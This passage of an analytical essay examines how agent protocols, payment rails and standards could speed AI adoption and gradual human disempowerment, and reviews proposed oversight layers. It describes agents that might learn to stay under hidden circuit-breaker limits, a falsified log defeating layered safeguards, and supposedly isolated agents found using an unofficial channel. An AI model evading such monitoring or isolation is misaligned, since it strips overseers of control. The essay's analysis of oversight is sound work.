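|---|---|---|
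| Doing most tasks acceptably | Most of the skill | Access to data and tools |
| Passing work between organisations without people | Clear instructions, and questions when something is ambiguous | Discovery, credentials, and a way to accept or dispute work |
| Handling money and contracts | Better bargaining and judgement of quality | Payments, spending limits and enforcement |
| Recovering from errors | Noticing and correcting mistakes | Logs, backups, refunds and compensation |

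Whether AI systems can do the tasks depends mostly on the model. For example, agents improved rapidly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index without having to find or hire each other. Physical work would also require robots, which agent protocols don't provide.

AI that can do only some tasks may not weaken workers at all. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wages presumably rise at first because everything else still depends on the tasks that people do, which makes their work more valuable.

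Passing work between organisations requires both a capable model and infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Critch and Russell in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because dealing with people slows them down. The companies could eventually supply one another without needing human workers or customers. Today's protocols support only part of this trade, since A2A has no step for accepting or disputing completed work.

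Money and contracts depend more on infrastructure and law. A better model can negotiate a better price, but it can't authorise itself to spend a company's money. Enforcement can partly make up for weak models, as in the board game where contracts written in code mainly helped the models that cooperated worst without them.

Recovering from errors matters more as chains of agents get longer. Suppose the ten agents in the earlier example, each 95% reliable, caught and fixed 80% of their mistakes. Each would become 99% reliable, and the task would succeed about 90% of the time instead of about 60%. A stronger model should catch more mistakes, and a good log makes them easier to trace. But nobody can reverse a completed blockchain payment, so recovery may also require an insurer or a court.

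### Could cheap connections cause sudden adoption?

Tomašev and colleagues expect the spread of agents to depend on economics as well as technology. When companies adopted electricity and computers, they first spent heavily on reorganising their work, and measured productivity fell before it rose. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. If standards make agents almost effortless to integrate, Tomašev and colleagues predict that "hyper-adoption" could follow, in which the agent economy becomes more complex faster than people can build safeguards for it.

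Whether cheaper connections have such a sudden effect depends on the other costs of using agents and on how much companies differ in what they gain from them. Suppose a company pays $10,000 to connect agents and another $20,000 to check them, insure them and fit them into its work. A standard that eliminated the connection cost would cut the total from $30,000 to $20,000. If companies' gains were spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the share using agents would rise from 70% to 80%. But if every company would gain between $22,000 and $28,000, the share would rise from zero to 100%.

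Nobody seems to have measured where real companies stand. Competition could move them closer together, because once several firms in an industry have cut their costs with agents, the others have more reason to follow.

The J-curve is evidence against the prediction, because a protocol doesn't reorganise a company's work. A better model might, so model progress could also cause a sudden jump in adoption.

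The rapid growth in MCP downloads suggests that developers have been quick to connect agents to tools. But real spending through x402 is still small, and there is little public evidence of a large economy in which agents trade with each other.

### What could slow it down

A company has reason to keep people involved when it hands work to an agent, because it remains responsible for the work and the results don't become easy to check just because the agent is easy to connect. The law could also require human approval for important decisions.

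But human approval can become a formality. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, compares the problem to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. If a company's agents send 2,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to consider properly, reviewing a day's requests takes nearly 17 hours. The company can hire more reviewers, ask for approval less often or let people click "allow" without reading. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict oversight to lose out to competitors that don't.

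Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim. Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law already holds a firm responsible as a single entity, which could be a precedent for treating groups of agents the same way. A client could then sue such a group over a false revenue figure. But a worker who loses influence because thousands of companies each made a lawful decision to automate has nobody obvious to sue. Liability would therefore slow careless adoption more than it would prevent disempowerment.

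Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but omits feedback that would limit it. People may organise against AI because of what they expect it to do, long before it has done it. Countries may also adopt it at different speeds, and a serious conflict could change its course. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's metaphor of technology opening a door that people may or may not choose to go through.

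This is a fair criticism of any account in which society declines without much resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect most limits on AI to be temporary. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that restrict AI may lose power to those that don't. The disagreement is largely about whether resistance would be strong and coordinated enough to overcome these incentives.

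People may also keep control of the connections. A company can block agents at its gateway, a platform can refuse outside agents, and a payment network can reject their transactions. These controls would prevent AI systems from operating entirely among themselves, but most people could still lose influence if a few companies controlled the gateways.

### Using the same connections for oversight

The infrastructure that lets agents work together also lets people identify agents, record and limit what they do, and stop them. Many organisations don't yet use it this way. According to NIST, users often share their passwords with agents, so the records show the user's name whether the user or the agent acted. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to whoever operates it, and short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. This is easier inside a company than in an online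 shop, which may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's login.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for markets in which agents trade.

| Layer | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Dealings between agents | Verified owners, deposits that dishonest agents forfeit, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Each agent that takes part | Resistance to attack, reliable shut-off |
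| Monitoring and oversight | The market as a whole | Live tracking of risks, independent investigators |
| Regulatory mechanisms | Law and outside institutions | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The proposed market would give each agent an identifier and keep records of where actions came from, both of which draw on work by Chan and colleagues. Its automatic halts resemble a stock exchange's circuit breakers. If transactions between some agents surged, the market could first slow those agents down or charge them more, then pause all non-essential activity if that failed. Because agents might learn to stay just below a fixed limit, the proposal hides the exact triggers and changes them.

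An overseer who stops an agent must also stop the work it has passed on. If the overseer shuts down Agent A, Agent C may still be working on A's request, and A2A doesn't guarantee that C can cancel it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to keep track of every delegated task.

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses 20% of dangerous events, only 0.16% get past all of them. But if all four rely on the same log and somebody falsifies it, as many as 20% could get through.

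The harder problem is that the proposal assumes a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, with a monitored gate for everything that goes in or out. MCP, A2A and x402 already operate outside any such market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents are valuable for what they do in the real world, but that every channel that lets them act there could also spread harm. Safer agents may also cost more to run and lose business to less safe ones, unless buyers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

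Central controls are also a target, because a company, a government or a powerful group of agents that captured them could switch off the safeguards or use them against others. Controls on official channels also don't cover unofficial ones, such as the one METR found supposedly isolated agents using in 2026.

### Watching the tools

Regulators could learn something without controlling the market, by tracking which tools agents can use. Stein identifies five changes that widen what agents can do:

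- from reading data to acting on it
- from narrow tools to general ones, such as a web browser
- from low-stakes work to high-stakes work
- from limited use to use across many fields and countries
- from tools that people write to tools that AI writes

Public tools can give early warning of what ordinary users will have later. A developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to Claude four months later, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT four months after that. Stein also tracked tools for financial transactions as part of a trial with UK financial authorities. One concern was that many agents with banking tools might withdraw money at the same time, causing something like a bank run.

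Counting public tools misses private ones and shows little about how people use general-purpose tools. An agent can use the same browser tool to look up a recipe or transfer money. To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. Tool counts can't show either, so regulators would probably need companies' payment records and internal logs.

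### What public bodies did in 2026

China went furthest towards an official standard for connecting agents. In June, its standards authorities released documents covering agents' identity codes, how agents describe and find each other, how they interact and how they call tools. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) describes them as technical guidance, so compliance is probably voluntary. It counts eight documents, whereas Zhao (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua, counts seven. More than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, helped write the documents.

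In the United States, NIST has concentrated on identity and security and has left protocols largely to industry. In February, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a programme to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project doesn't initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*), which are the agents a company would meet through an open registry.

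In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens for online services generally. A month later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, including monitoring agents, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before a restart. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them.

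In August, a US intelligence official said that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). International bodies such as the ISO and the ITU are working on other parts of AI standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less duplication than one might expect between two of the main internet standards groups.

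Both governments want standards to make agents safer and more widely used. Zhao reports that China's documents should reduce custom development and establish identity checks and tracing, and NIST warns that a lack of trust could hold back adoption. Better identity checks may therefore speed up the spread of agents as well as help people monitor it. In the earlier example, if better checks halved the $20,000 cost of checking, insuring and integrating agents, the share of companies using them would rise from 80% to 90%.

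### How much depends on the best models

Much of gradual disempowerment could happen with hardly any open infrastructure. A bank can use private connectors to replace its analysts with AI, and a government can automate its tax office on its own computers. An AI companion that shapes a person's beliefs doesn't need a registry or a payment protocol. Connections between organisations matter most in the economy, though even there people do much of their work inside a single company.

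The capability of frontier models also determines how many tasks still need a person. In November 2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fell short of human professionals on more than half of the projects. As long as AI can't do some important work, the people who do it keep some bargaining power. Connectors can't give a model skills it lacks, but better models can also write many of the connectors that are missing.

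An AI system can replace a person even if it does the work less well. Suppose a person does a job for $50 and makes mistakes that cost $2 on average, while an agent does it for $5 and makes mistakes that cost $20. The agent is less reliable but costs $25 in total instead of $52. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about songs and stories, where people already use AI widely because it is cheap and can tailor its output, even when the best human work is better.

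Even a highly capable model has little direct power if it can only read files and give advice. It gains power when people let it spend money, sign contracts and assign work to others, which requires credentials, payment systems and legal permission. These matter most for automated companies that trade with one another.

Better models seem more important for making people unnecessary, while infrastructure has more effect on how much gets done without people before then. The effect of infrastructure could matter a great deal in a case Tomašev and colleagues describe, where a network of agents sets its own goals and hires people only for narrow jobs, such as specialist or physical work. Those people would still earn wages and could refuse to work, but they wouldn't choose what the work was for. The models wouldn't need to be able to do every task, as long as the network had the money and legal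 means to hire people for the rest.
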